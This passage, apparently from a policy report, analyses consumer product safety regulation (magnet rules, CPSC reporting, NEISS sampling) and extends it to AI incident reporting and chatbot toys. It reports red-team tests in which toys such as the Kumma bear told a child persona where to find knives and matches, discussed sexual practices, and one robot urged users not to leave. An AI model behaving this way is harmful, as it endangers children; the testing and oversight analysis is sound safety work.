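| Measure | Before | Restricted | After the 2016 ruling |
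|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per year, from CPSC | 2,300 (2010–13) | 1,300 (2014–16) | 2,400 (2017–21) |
| Emergency visits per 100,000 people, from Physician's Weekly | 3.58 (2009–12) | 2.83 (2013–16) | 5.16 (2017–19) |
| Poison-centre cases per year, from Pediatrics Nationwide | Baseline | Down 33% (2012–17) | Up 444% (to October 2019) |

The annual estimates in CPSC's *Safety Standard for Magnets* (2022) come from a national sample of hospital emergency departments. Staff read short case notes, count the children who swallowed magnets, and scale the count up to the whole country. The study summarised by Physician's Weekly uses the same hospital system, so it isn't an independent check, but it groups the years differently, which matters.

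Pediatrics Nationwide's *Calls to Poison Centers About High-Powered Magnets Increased by 444%* describes a study that used a separate source, poison-centre calls made between 2008 and October 2019 about people aged 19 or younger. People choose whether to call, so publicity about magnets could raise the number of calls without any change in how often children swallow them. This may be one reason the increase is so much larger than in the hospital data.

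Many of the injuries were serious. A study of 596 patients at 25 children's hospitals, covering 2017 to 2019, found that 46% needed a procedure such as surgery or an endoscopy. Nearly 10% had complications, including holes in the intestine.

### Did the rule cause the change?

Lois Lee, a doctor who studied the early hospital data, described "a clear connection" between the restrictions and the fall in injuries, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *Avoiding a dangerous attraction to magnets*. However, injuries began to fall before the rule existed, which is the main difficulty with crediting it for the decline.

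An appeals court struck down the first rule in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Ebel, 2016). According to the opinion, the CPSC ordered the 13 leading distributors in May 2012 to report what they knew about the hazard, and by July ten had agreed to stop selling magnet sets. Companies had sold about 2.7 million sets from 2009 to 2012, but sales then dropped below 25,000 a year. Judge Ebel concluded that the agency hadn't explained why it still needed a rule when its enforcement of existing law was already reducing injuries.

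Opponents of the second rule also argue, in *2022 in scope comparison*, that the CPSC's choice of periods exaggerates the benefit of the first rule. The agency counts 2014 as a year of restriction although the rule didn't take effect until April 2015, reasoning that companies were already preparing for it. With the years grouped this way, emergency visits fell by 43%. The study reported by Physician's Weekly counts 2013 as a restricted year too, and the rate in that study fell by only 21%.

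This objection strengthens the case for removing the magnets, even though it weakens the case for the rule itself. Fewer children swallowed magnets when fewer were on sale, whether companies stopped selling them because of a rule or because of pressure from the CPSC. A review of studies from several countries, reported by the BMJ Group (2025), also links removing magnets from the market to fewer injuries, although children everywhere still swallow them.

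Other explanations fit the data less well. Hobby groups that challenged the second rule argued that children had been swallowing more small objects of every kind. In the opinion upholding the rule, *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Moritz (2025) replied that magnet cases began rising in 2017, before the general increase, and that a general increase couldn't explain the earlier fall. (Moritz also wrote that nearly 10% of the children in the hospital study died, but that figure was for complications.) Good Morning America's *Kids swallowing magnets despite stricter safety rules* mentions better reporting as a possible factor. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but not easily the fall before it.

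One weakness in the CPSC's evidence is that emergency doctors rarely record which product a magnet came from. Staff couldn't tell in about three-quarters of the hospital cases. The agency assumes that most of these involved magnet sets and similar products, partly because the numbers fell and rose with the restrictions. That assumption is sensible, but it makes the argument partly circular, because the agency is also trying to explain that trend. The yearly estimates are also noisy. Those for 2019 and 2020 were higher than those for 2015 and 2016, but the difference was not statistically significant.

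The rise after 2016 is probably the best evidence that the rule prevented harm that enforcement alone could not. The court overturned the rule because of gaps in the agency's reasoning, not because children's behaviour had changed, and magnet sets returned to the market. The CPSC kept recalling them, but the sellers had changed. Of the 69 online sellers a contractor found in 2018, only nine still offered magnet sets by 2020, and 29 new ones had appeared. The agency could negotiate with 13 distributors in 2012, but persuading dozens of short-lived online shops one at a time is much harder. The hobby groups blamed the increase on reduced enforcement, which may also have contributed. Because the rules changed nationwide at once, there is no group of unaffected children to compare with.

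The toy standard also provides some support. The CPSC reports far fewer recalls of children's toys for dangerous magnets after 2010 than before. Among the 310 hospital cases from 2010 to 2021 in which staff could identify the type of product, only 13 involved toys covered by the standard, while 245 involved magnet sets, jewellery and similar products outside it. This is what one would expect if the standard worked, but it doesn't prove that it did, because we don't know how many of each product were in people's homes.

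The second rule also addressed some of the court's criticisms. It exempts magnets sold only for teaching, research or professional use, because teachers and physicists had complained about losing a useful tool. For its main calculation, the CPSC counted only injuries it could link to the regulated products, and estimated that these injuries cost society $51.8 million a year. It estimated that the rule would cost consumers and companies between $2 million and $35 million.

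### Where standards fall short

Standards usually follow injuries. ASTM added magnet limits to the toy standard in 2007 after children had swallowed magnets from toys. In August 2025, the CPSC approved stricter requirements for water beads, which expand when wet, after injury reports showed that the toy standard didn't cover all their hazards. Standards can also take many years. The CPSC first proposed to regulate magnet sets in 2012 and had no lasting rule until 2022. Inclined sleepers were on sale for almost twelve years before the agency finished a rule that covered them. AI companies now often replace their models within months, so a standard that took this long could describe products that nobody uses any more.

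Even a good standard depends on honest testing. The CPSC had approved 702 laboratories to test children's products by September 2025, according to GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026). Of these, 37 belonged to manufacturers and had to show that the owner couldn't influence the results. But independent laboratories have customers to keep, and they can cheat too. In 2022 the CPSC withdrew its approval from two of them, one for issuing false test reports and the other for putting a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports.

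The CPSC doesn't look very hard for such cases. It checks past violations associated with manufacturers' own laboratories, but doesn't regularly do the same for independent or government laboratories. Outside parties prompted 19 of its 21 investigations into laboratories between 2014 and August 2025. It also can't inspect many goods itself. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country in the 2024 fiscal year, and the CPSC had staff at only 23 of 328 ports.

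Limits can become outdated too. The 2008 act requires the CPSC to review its lead limits at least every five years and to lower them if technologically feasible. GAO found that the CPSC had never done so, which officials attributed to a lack of resources.

### The argument over new rules

The CPSC has become more reluctant to write rules. A January 2025 presidential order requires federal agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. Under Peter Feldman, its acting chairman in 2025, the agency focused more on enforcing existing rules, particularly against Chinese imports. The White House has proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services.

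There are serious arguments for this approach. The law favours voluntary standards and requires the CPSC to choose the least burdensome requirement that reduces the risk enough. Testing costs weigh most on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread them over. A new rule won't stop sellers who already ignore the old ones, but blocking their shipments might. The approach still allows some new standards, such as the water bead rule.

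Consumer groups reply that too many products have no mandatory standard. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Product Safety* calls for strong mandatory standards, more money for an independent CPSC and an end to the legal cap on its fines. It cites a 2023 survey in which 99% of Americans expected manufacturers to design and test products for safety before selling them, and the 12.7 million product-related injuries that emergency departments treated that year. The injury figure is a weak argument for new standards by itself, because it includes many accidents, such as falls on stairs, that a product rule might not prevent. The Rock 'n Play is a stronger argument, because it was covered by a voluntary standard from 2015 and its angle was exactly at the standard's limit.

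## How much harm goes unreported?

There is no good measure of what share of consumer product injuries the CPSC hears about. Researchers have measured the equivalent for medicines many times and typically find that about 6% of harmful reactions reach the authorities. Companies and regulators tend to act once they have several reports about the same product, so when few people report injuries, more people get hurt before anyone acts.

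The CPSC learns about harm from companies, the public, death certificates, news stories and a sample of hospitals. Only the hospital sample can support a national estimate of injuries, and it doesn't depend on companies reporting harm.

### What companies have to report

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report safety problems. According to CPSC, a firm must report within 24 hours of obtaining information about a dangerous defect, an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or a violation of a safety rule. A firm that is unsure whether it must report can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency presumes the firm knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found.

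The duty to report doesn't depend on an injury, so the toy truck's maker may have to report loose wheels before any child has choked. Under a separate rule, toy companies must report any case in which a child chokes on a small part and dies, is seriously injured, stops breathing even briefly, or receives medical treatment.

Late reports can be expensive. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum penalty at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, starting in January 2022. The penalty statute, published on govinfo, requires a new schedule every five years, so the next was due by 1 December 2026. One penalty for a late report, about treadmills that had injured more than 70 people, was $16.875 million, close to the $17.15 million maximum, according to a bill summary from the Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Consumer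 Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026).

Executives can also go to prison. In June 2025 a judge sentenced two of them to 38 and 40 months for conspiring to defraud the CPSC and failing to report defective dehumidifiers. The Department of Justice's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers* links the machines to more than 450 fires and describes the case as the first of its kind against executives under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

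The fines may still be too small to deter a large company. The maximum fine for a series of violations is about half of what Fisher-Price earned from the Rock 'n Play in 2017 alone. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation can cost much more, but they also give a company a reason to keep quiet.

Companies sent the CPSC only 467 reports in the 2011 fiscal year, according to GAO. One report can cover millions of units, so the low count doesn't prove that companies were hiding anything. Outsiders can't easily check, because the law keeps the reports confidential unless the agency files a complaint, agrees on a remedy or publishes a safety finding, or the maker consents. *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Has No Assurance* (Staats, 1978), an early government audit, found that the agency had no programme for telling firms about their duty to report, and that firms often didn't know when it applied.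 The CPSC now publishes detailed guidance, which should help honest firms more than dishonest ones.

### Complaints, death certificates and hospital records

GAO's figures for the 2011 fiscal year show how much the sources differ in size:

| Source | Reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital sample | 400,000 | The product may not have caused the injury |
| Consumers, doctors and others | 13,000 | Reports are often incomplete, and sending one is optional |
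| Death certificates | 8,000 | They arrive two or three years late and rarely identify the product |
| News stories | 6,207 | Journalists cover only some accidents |
| Companies | 467 | The company must recognise the problem and admit it |

The hospital sample is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS). To draw the sample, CPSC groups hospitals by location and emergency department size, with a separate group for children's hospitals. According to *Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026), a coordinator reads each day's emergency records, picks out the injuries that involve a consumer product, and enters the patient's age, a product code and a short account of the accident. The codes are fairly detailed, with separate ones for riding mowers and walk-behind mowers.

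The CPSC then scales up these records, as it did for the magnet estimates. *NEISS Data Highlights* lists 891 recorded martial arts injuries for 2024, which represent an estimated 34,538 nationwide, or about 39 injuries per record. The agency's published sampling error implies a margin of about 22% either way, so the true number was probably between 27,000 and 42,000.

This method avoids two common reasons that harm goes unreported. A manufacturer can't withhold a case, and a patient doesn't have to blame the product or complain to anyone. A parent who brings in a child with a cut hand only has to tell the doctor what happened.

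NEISS is much worse at finding rare hazards. At 39 injuries per record, a product that sends 100 people a year to emergency departments would produce two or three records, which staff could easily overlook among hundreds of thousands. NEISS also misses people who see their own doctor, treat themselves or die without reaching a hospital. Its sample has shrunk from about 96 hospitals at the time of GAO's 2012 audit to what CPSC (2026) puts at roughly 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments, with none in 14 states.

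### Where researchers have measured the gap

To find out what share of events people report, researchers need a second, more complete count to compare with the reports. For medicines, they can get one by following a group of patients or reading hospital records. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of harmful drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Several of the hospital studies found similarly high figures for severe reactions.

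Underreporting may have been worse for medical devices. GAO estimated in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the US Food and Drug Administration. Many of these problems hurt nobody, and the estimate dates from before Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices.

Neither figure applies directly to toys or toasters. Doctors know that drugs have side effects and that a reporting system exists. Most parents have probably never heard of the CPSC's reporting website, so they may report even less often than doctors do. But a toaster fire is easier to recognise than a drug reaction that looks like the patient's illness.

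The Rock 'n Play, an infant sleeper, provides a rough estimate for one consumer product. The 2019 recall announcement included only about a third of the pre-recall deaths known by 2023. The sleeper may not have caused every death in either count, and other deaths may never become known. An infant's death normally leads to an investigation, so near misses, such as a baby found face down but breathing, probably went uncounted even more often.

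Consumers and others filed 13,000 reports in 2011, about one for every thousand product-related injuries that emergency departments treated in 2023. This ratio isn't a reporting rate, because many of those injuries were everyday accidents that nobody would think to report.

### What a low reporting rate costs

Suppose people report a share *r* of harmful events, and the company or regulator acts after *k* reports. On average, about *k*/*r* events will have happened by then. When *k* is ten, about 20 events will have happened if people report half of them, and about 200 if they report 5%.

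These are averages. If each event has the same independent chance of producing a report, the standard deviation of the number of events before action is √(*k*(1 − *r*))/*r*. That is between four and five events at a reporting rate of 50%, and about 62 at 5%. Low reporting therefore makes the number of events before action less predictable as well as higher. Real reports aren't independent, because one news story can prompt dozens of people to come forward.

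A reporting rate of 5% can arise without a conspiracy. It would result if half of the injured people realised the product was responsible, a fifth of those complained to the company, and the company passed on half of the complaints (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). If the threat of prison made the company pass on every complaint, the rate would rise to 10% and the regulator would act after 100 events instead of 200. That would be a big improvement, but 90% of events would still go unreported.

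At the same reporting rate and threshold, a popular product and an obscure one hurt the same number of people before the last report needed for action, because the formula doesn't include the number of users. But the time this takes can differ greatly. A toy that injures 20 children a year would take ten years to reach 200 injuries, while the chatbot imagined earlier, with 100 harmful failures a day, would reach 200 in two days.

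Any delay after the tenth report matters far more for the chatbot. During a 30-day investigation, the toy would injure one or two more children, while the chatbot would fail another 3,000 times. The best way to prevent toy injuries is to get more people to report them, but the best way to prevent chatbot failures may be to act faster on the reports that have already arrived. Rare AI failures would be more like the toy injuries in this respect.

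All this assumes that someone can pick out the ten relevant reports. A developer with millions of complaints about slow replies and bad recipes may not notice ten about self-harm. Unlike the toy company, though, it can search the conversations themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this. Fast filters check messages as they pass through, slower ones re-examine anything suspicious, and developers periodically review stored logs for patterns.

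Automated searches still miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered faults in running the services, which are probably easier to detect automatically than a conversation that gradually reinforces someone's delusion. Even if the developer finds the failure, the public and the regulator may never hear about it.

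### What AI incident databases record

Most public knowledge of AI failures comes from the press. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lets anyone submit alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in reputable news media. Both collections are more like the CPSC's folder of news stories than like NEISS.

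NEISS produces a record for each patient, while an incident database may have one entry for a failure that affected thousands of people. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether to count the same fault in many conversations as one incident or many. A rising number of entries could therefore mean more harm, more news coverage or a change in how editors divide up the cases.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study how failures come to light. They narrowed 1,365 records to 480 by keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't fit. They used software to search these records for signs that companies had done what two laws require, and a voluntary US framework recommends, once an AI system is in use.

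Companies found only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases. Of the incidents serious enough that the EU AI Act's reporting duty seemed relevant, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. Yet 57.5% of all the incidents involved some kind of recall, suspension or removal, often after outsiders had exposed the problem.

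The 24 incidents that companies' monitoring caught are 5% of the sample, but the sample includes only incidents that the public knows about, so 5% is not a reporting rate. A fault that a company finds and quietly fixes rarely makes the news. If companies had found another 2,000 failures that never became public, their monitoring would have caught 82% of the total instead of 5%. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably leaves out many such cases.

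The 82.9% has different problems. It shows how little the public can see, but it doesn't measure how often companies broke the law. The software looked for keywords, and nobody has yet checked its coding against the judgement of legal experts. A missing keyword may only mean that the journalist didn't ask whether the company had told a regulator. The same method applied to news stories about toys would also find little evidence of section 15(b) reports, because the law keeps most of them confidential. More importantly, many of the incidents happened before the EU reporting duty was in force, and many happened outside the EU.

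The study also reports that companies at least partly met the EU monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents they discovered themselves, but in only 5.3% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the coders used how an incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring, and a company that discovers its own fault is almost by definition doing some monitoring.

### Which AI incidents companies must report

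Three laws require AI incidents to be reported, or soon will. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as some that help choose job applicants or control medical devices. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
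|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | Same as California |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
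| Start | December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Near misses | No | Only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | Same as California |

The definitions and the EU and California deadlines follow Sidhu and colleagues. The EU dates reflect a postponement that The National Law Review reported in July 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. An earlier version of the act used much higher thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, before legislators adopted California's definition.

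If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to attempt suicide and the user dies, California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not require a report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One death after an ordinary conversation falls well short of that, and it is hard to describe as a loss of control over the model.

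The EU Act counts a death as a serious incident even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. But a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. That requirement could cover this death if the chatbot ran on such a model and the developer learned what had happened.

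If a relative interrupts the conversation and the user survives unharmed, none of the three laws requires a report, although the hazard is the same. Most everyday harms fall outside them too:

- A user follows bad advice about medicines and feels ill for a week.
- A chatbot agrees with someone's delusions for months, and they lose their job.
- A child has sexual conversations with a chatbot character.
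- A lawyer files a document with invented court cases.

Some of these might count as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights in the EU, depending on the system and the facts. Other laws fill a few gaps. The EU's data protection law requires companies to report many leaks of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Counting the times this safeguard worked is useful but reveals little about the times it failed.

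If Section 15(b) applied to chatbots, it would treat the interrupted conversation differently, because a company would have to report evidence that its product tends to encourage self-harm even if no user had harmed themselves. But a toy company may learn of a dangerous defect once in several years, while an AI developer's filters may flag thousands of worrying replies every day. Reporting each one would overwhelm the regulator. It would make more sense to require a report when the developer finds a pattern of dangerous replies, with a lower threshold for the most severe hazards.

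### What an AI version of NEISS would need

Even with better reporting duties, the regulator would still depend on what companies notice and admit. An AI counterpart to NEISS would need a sample that companies don't choose, a known chance of including each case, and trained reviewers who use the same definitions.

The cheapest version would use hospitals. Emergency staff could ask patients whether a chatbot contributed to an injury, an overdose or a crisis, and coordinators could record the answer. But a coordinator can only code what the doctor has written down. In about three-quarters of the magnet cases, the record didn't identify the product, and a chatbot conversation, unlike a swallowed magnet, leaves nothing in the body for a doctor to find. The current rules also tell hospitals to leave out suicide attempts by adults, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals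 Share Emergency Room Records*. And many of the harms listed above wouldn't send anyone to an emergency department.

Another approach is to sample conversations. Simple random sampling won't work for rare failures. If one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong, reviewers would need to read about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They could instead sample mostly from conversations that the developer's filters have flagged, much as NEISS treats children's hospitals as a separate group.

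Suppose a billion conversations a day contain 100 dangerous failures, and the filters flag 100,000 conversations that include 80 of them. Reviewers who read 5,000 of the flagged conversations at random would find about four failures. Since they read one in 20, they could estimate that the flagged group contained about 80. They would probably miss the other 20, which are among the almost one billion conversations the filters didn't flag. A regulator could find more of these by running several developers' filters on the same sample, but some failures could still pass every filter.

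The text of a conversation also doesn't show what the user did next. To find out, someone would have to contact a small number of users and ask. The CPSC does similar follow-up in fewer than 1% of NEISS cases.

Privacy objections would be strongest here, and the CPSC already faces them over NEISS itself. In July 2026 it announced a replacement called NEISS-R, which would collect electronic records from about 100 hospitals across all 50 states. A contractor, Konza Health, would filter the records and send the agency what it needs. KFF Health News reported that the contractor wanted names and addresses for all emergency patients and had told hospitals they must take part. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, refused. Patients have some reason to worry, because the CPSC improperly released the personal health information of about 30,000 people between 2017 and 2019.

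The agency has since softened its position. Peter Feldman, its acting chairman, said in August that participation would remain voluntary. The contractor would store contact details separately for up to six months, for use in the rare cases that need investigation, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). In a September letter, the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026) still objected that NEISS had worked for decades without patients' identities. In November, four members of Congress also questioned the use of AI to analyse the data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky and Blumenthal Lead Call for Trump Administration to Halt Program* (2026).

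The CPSC has good reason to modernise, because its old system is slow and produces tens of thousands of errors a year. A voluntary system could also skew the data, because hospitals that refuse may treat different patients from those that agree. But Consumer Reports' *Product injury data should be modernized* argues convincingly that the agency can study injury trends without a contractor collecting everyone's personal details.

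Sharing chat logs would be harder to defend than sharing emergency records. An emergency record describes one visit, while a chat history can hold months of confessions, along with the names of friends and employers, so deleting the user's name may not hide who they are. American hospitals also have clear legal permission to share records. The health privacy law HIPAA lets them do so with a public health authority without the patient's consent, according to CPSC's *NEISS Overview Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). An AI developer would need similar legal permission to let outsiders read conversations. Some distressed users might stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew an official could be reading, and they might not talk to a person instead.

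A workable system would probably keep the conversations on the developer's computers. Independent reviewers could read a sample there and take away only codes and totals, and the developer could ask selected users whether they were willing to answer questions. Other researchers would find it harder to check the results, but a leak would do much less damage. This system would not work for open-weight models, because no company has the logs. For those, the regulator would have to rely on hospitals, surveys and people who choose to complain.

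## How do age-grading rules work, and do they reach AI toys and chatbots?

Age grading means deciding which ages a product suits, and therefore which safety requirements it must meet. For American toys the most important age is three. Children younger than that put almost anything in their mouths, so their toys can't have small parts, which are allowed in toys for older children. This gives manufacturers a reason to print a higher age on the box, so regulators need a way to overrule them.

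The same rules apply only to the body of a teddy bear with a chatbot inside, including its eyes, seams and paint. No federal toy standard limits what the chatbot may say to a child.

### How the CPSC decides a toy's age

The small-parts regulation, in force since 1980, gives three factors for deciding whether a toy is for children under three. One is the manufacturer's stated intent, such as on a label, but only if that statement is reasonable. The others are how the company advertises the toy and whether people commonly recognise it as a toy for that age. The regulation also lists examples of toys for under-threes, including teethers, bath toys, blocks and stuffed animals.

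For less obvious cases, CPSC staff use the agency's *Age Determination Guidelines* (2020), which describe what children can do and what they enjoy at each age up to 12. Staff consider the number and size of a toy's parts, the skill needed to use them, and how realistic the toy looks. For example, a toddler is happy to push a simple vehicle across the floor, while an older child is more likely to want doors that open, a remote control or something to build.

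For example, a toy truck might be labelled "3+" even though it is chunky and rounded, has a smiling face on the bonnet, and is pictured in the online shop with a toddler pushing it. Staff would probably conclude that it suits two-year-olds, in which case the label isn't reasonable and the small-parts ban applies.

A laboratory next checks whether the truck contains or sheds a small part. The test cylinder is 31.7 millimetres wide, with a sloping floor that makes it 25.4 millimetres deep on one side and 57.1 on the other. The cylinder is roughly the size of a young child's fully expanded throat. Any piece that fits completely inside, in any position and without squeezing, is a small part. The truck's wheels are 28 millimetres across and would fit, but they are still attached, so the truck passes as sold.

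The laboratory then carries out use-and-abuse tests, which imitate what children do to toys. The force depends on the age group:

| Test | Up to 18 months | Over 18 months to 3 years | Over 3 to 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops onto a hard floor | 10 from 137 cm | 4 from 91 cm | 4 from 91 cm |
| Twisting a part | 0.23 newton metres | 0.34 newton metres | 0.45 newton metres |
| Pulling a part | 4.5 kg | 6.8 kg | 6.8 kg |
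| Pressing on the toy | 9 kg | 11 kg | 14 kg |

Suppose a wheel comes off at a pull of five kilograms and fits in the cylinder. The truck fails, and nobody may sell it, whatever age is printed on the box. If the truck had been a detailed model that appealed mainly to five-year-olds, the same wheel would have been legal. A toy for children aged three to five needs a choking warning if it has small parts when sold, but not if they come off only in testing.

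The manufacturer could solve the problem by making the wheels larger. A wheel more than 31.7 millimetres across never fits in the cylinder, however thin it is, because tilting a disc doesn't reduce its greatest width. A 33-millimetre wheel could still be dangerous, though. Children have choked on balls too large for the cylinder, so US law sets a bigger limit of 44.4 millimetres for balls meant for under-threes.

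Still, the test is cheap, and two laboratories should normally get the same result. No equivalent test exists for conversation. A chatbot can answer the same question safely once and dangerously the next time, and testers have no agreed list of questions to ask.

### What European law adds

The EU's 2009 Toy Safety Directive covers toys for children under 14 and bans small parts in toys for children under 3. A manufacturer can't avoid the ban by warning that a toy is unsuitable for children under 3 if the toy's function, size and characteristics show that it is suitable for them.

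The directive goes further than US law by requiring manufacturers to analyse a toy's chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity hazards before selling it, and to assess how far children might be exposed to them. The list doesn't include hazards from what a toy might say.

A new Toy Safety Regulation (2025/2509) will fill part of that gap. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of its requirements don't apply until 1 August 2030. Manufacturers will then have to consider children's mental health where relevant, as with digital toys. A company selling a talking bear would need to ask whether the bear could frighten a child or make the child dependent on it. The law doesn't specify a test for this, so a lot will depend on the standards that committees write before 2030.

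The EU's AI Act may reach some toys sooner. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament's explanation of the act cites a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour in children. But a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm, which is much harder than checking whether a toy's wheel fits inside a test cylinder. The act's duties for high-risk systems apply to AI in toys only if the AI is a safety component or itself the regulated product, and only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Many chatbot toys may not meet these conditions.

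### The 2025 tests and the Kumma bear

Before 2025, conversational toys mostly chose from lines that writers had prepared. Mattel's Hello Barbie, released in 2015, sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, which picked a reply from thousands of scripted ones. A toy based on a large language model instead composes a new reply each time, so its manufacturer can't read everything it might say before selling it.

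The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested some of these toys for its annual safety report, published on 13 November 2025. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe how the group bought four of them. One couldn't hold an internet connection, which left three:

- Grok, a $99 stuffed rocket from Curio, for ages 3 to 12 (unrelated to the AI model of that name)
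- Miko 3, a $199 robot with a screen, for ages 5 to 10
- Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, with no stated age range

The researchers set the user's age to five on the two toys that had an age setting. They asked the toys where to find dangerous household objects and brought up sex, drugs and violence. They also held conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation continues. Finally, they looked at privacy, parental controls and how the toys responded when a user wanted to stop playing.

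Grok refused most of the questions about dangerous objects but suggested looking in a kitchen drawer for plastic bags. Miko 3 gave likely places to find plastic bags and matches, and Kumma gave likely places for both of these as well as knives and pills. In longer conversations with its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced new ones itself. When the researchers switched it to a model from Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

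Miko 3 avoided the worst of these failures partly because it usually kept no memory from one prompt to the next, so a user couldn't lead it gradually towards a forbidden topic. This probably made the robot duller, but it was more dependable than a filter that has to recognise every bad reply. Miko 3 had other problems. When one researcher said they were leaving, it replied that it would stay with them as long as they wanted. It also sometimes misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game and began talking about the game.

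These tests show that the hazard exists, but they don't measure the risk. The researchers were adults looking for failures, they tried only three working toys, and they didn't publish failure rates. A child would be unlikely to use the sexual term that started one of Kumma's worst conversations, as the researchers acknowledged, but a four-year-old could easily ask where the matches are.

One day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's rules. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, Kumma, but it was on sale again within a month, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article from December 2025. When PIRG retested Kumma, it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy fixed the bear quickly, but only after outsiders had bought it and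 published what it said.

Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested a slightly different group of toys in January and judged 27% of their replies unsuitable for children. The test was designed to find problems, so this figure does not estimate how much of what a child hears from such a toy is unsuitable. Klein (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* that the organisation advised parents to keep AI toys away from children under five and to use "extreme caution" up to age 13.

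### Models that aren't for children

OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that it doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models. But it lets other companies build children's products on them if those companies keep minors safe and don't expose them to unsuitable content. It also offers tools for detecting harmful replies, though Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy companies had to use them.

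A later PIRG report, from March 2026, found more than two dozen toys whose online advertisements claimed they ran on leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Sellers sometimes exaggerate, so the advertisements don't prove which model each toy used. The researchers also tried building such products themselves. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that they could make a teddy bear chatbot in 15 minutes, and that major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card.

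This arrangement makes it easy for each company to rely on the other. The AI developer can point to its terms of use, and the toy company can point to the safeguards built into the model. Dorel similarly trusted an industry standard for its inclined sleepers and never consulted a doctor. A toy company that buys plastic must still have the finished toy tested for lead, but no law requires an equivalent test for the model inside it.

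### The 2026 tests and the retailers

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next annual report, published in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two did badly. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers and suggested where to look for bleach and batteries. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

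Alilo's bunny had already failed PIRG's tests in 2025, and the company had promised a detailed review. PIRG concluded that whatever the company had changed wasn't enough. Kumma, by contrast, now ended inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. The two companies had learned about a similar problem at about the same time, but only one seems to have fixed it. Buyers couldn't tell which one without testing the toys themselves.

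Miko 3 had also improved. It protested less when users left, and parents could turn its chatbot off completely. Other toys raised privacy problems. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher even though its "Minor Mode", which was supposed to prevent this, was on.

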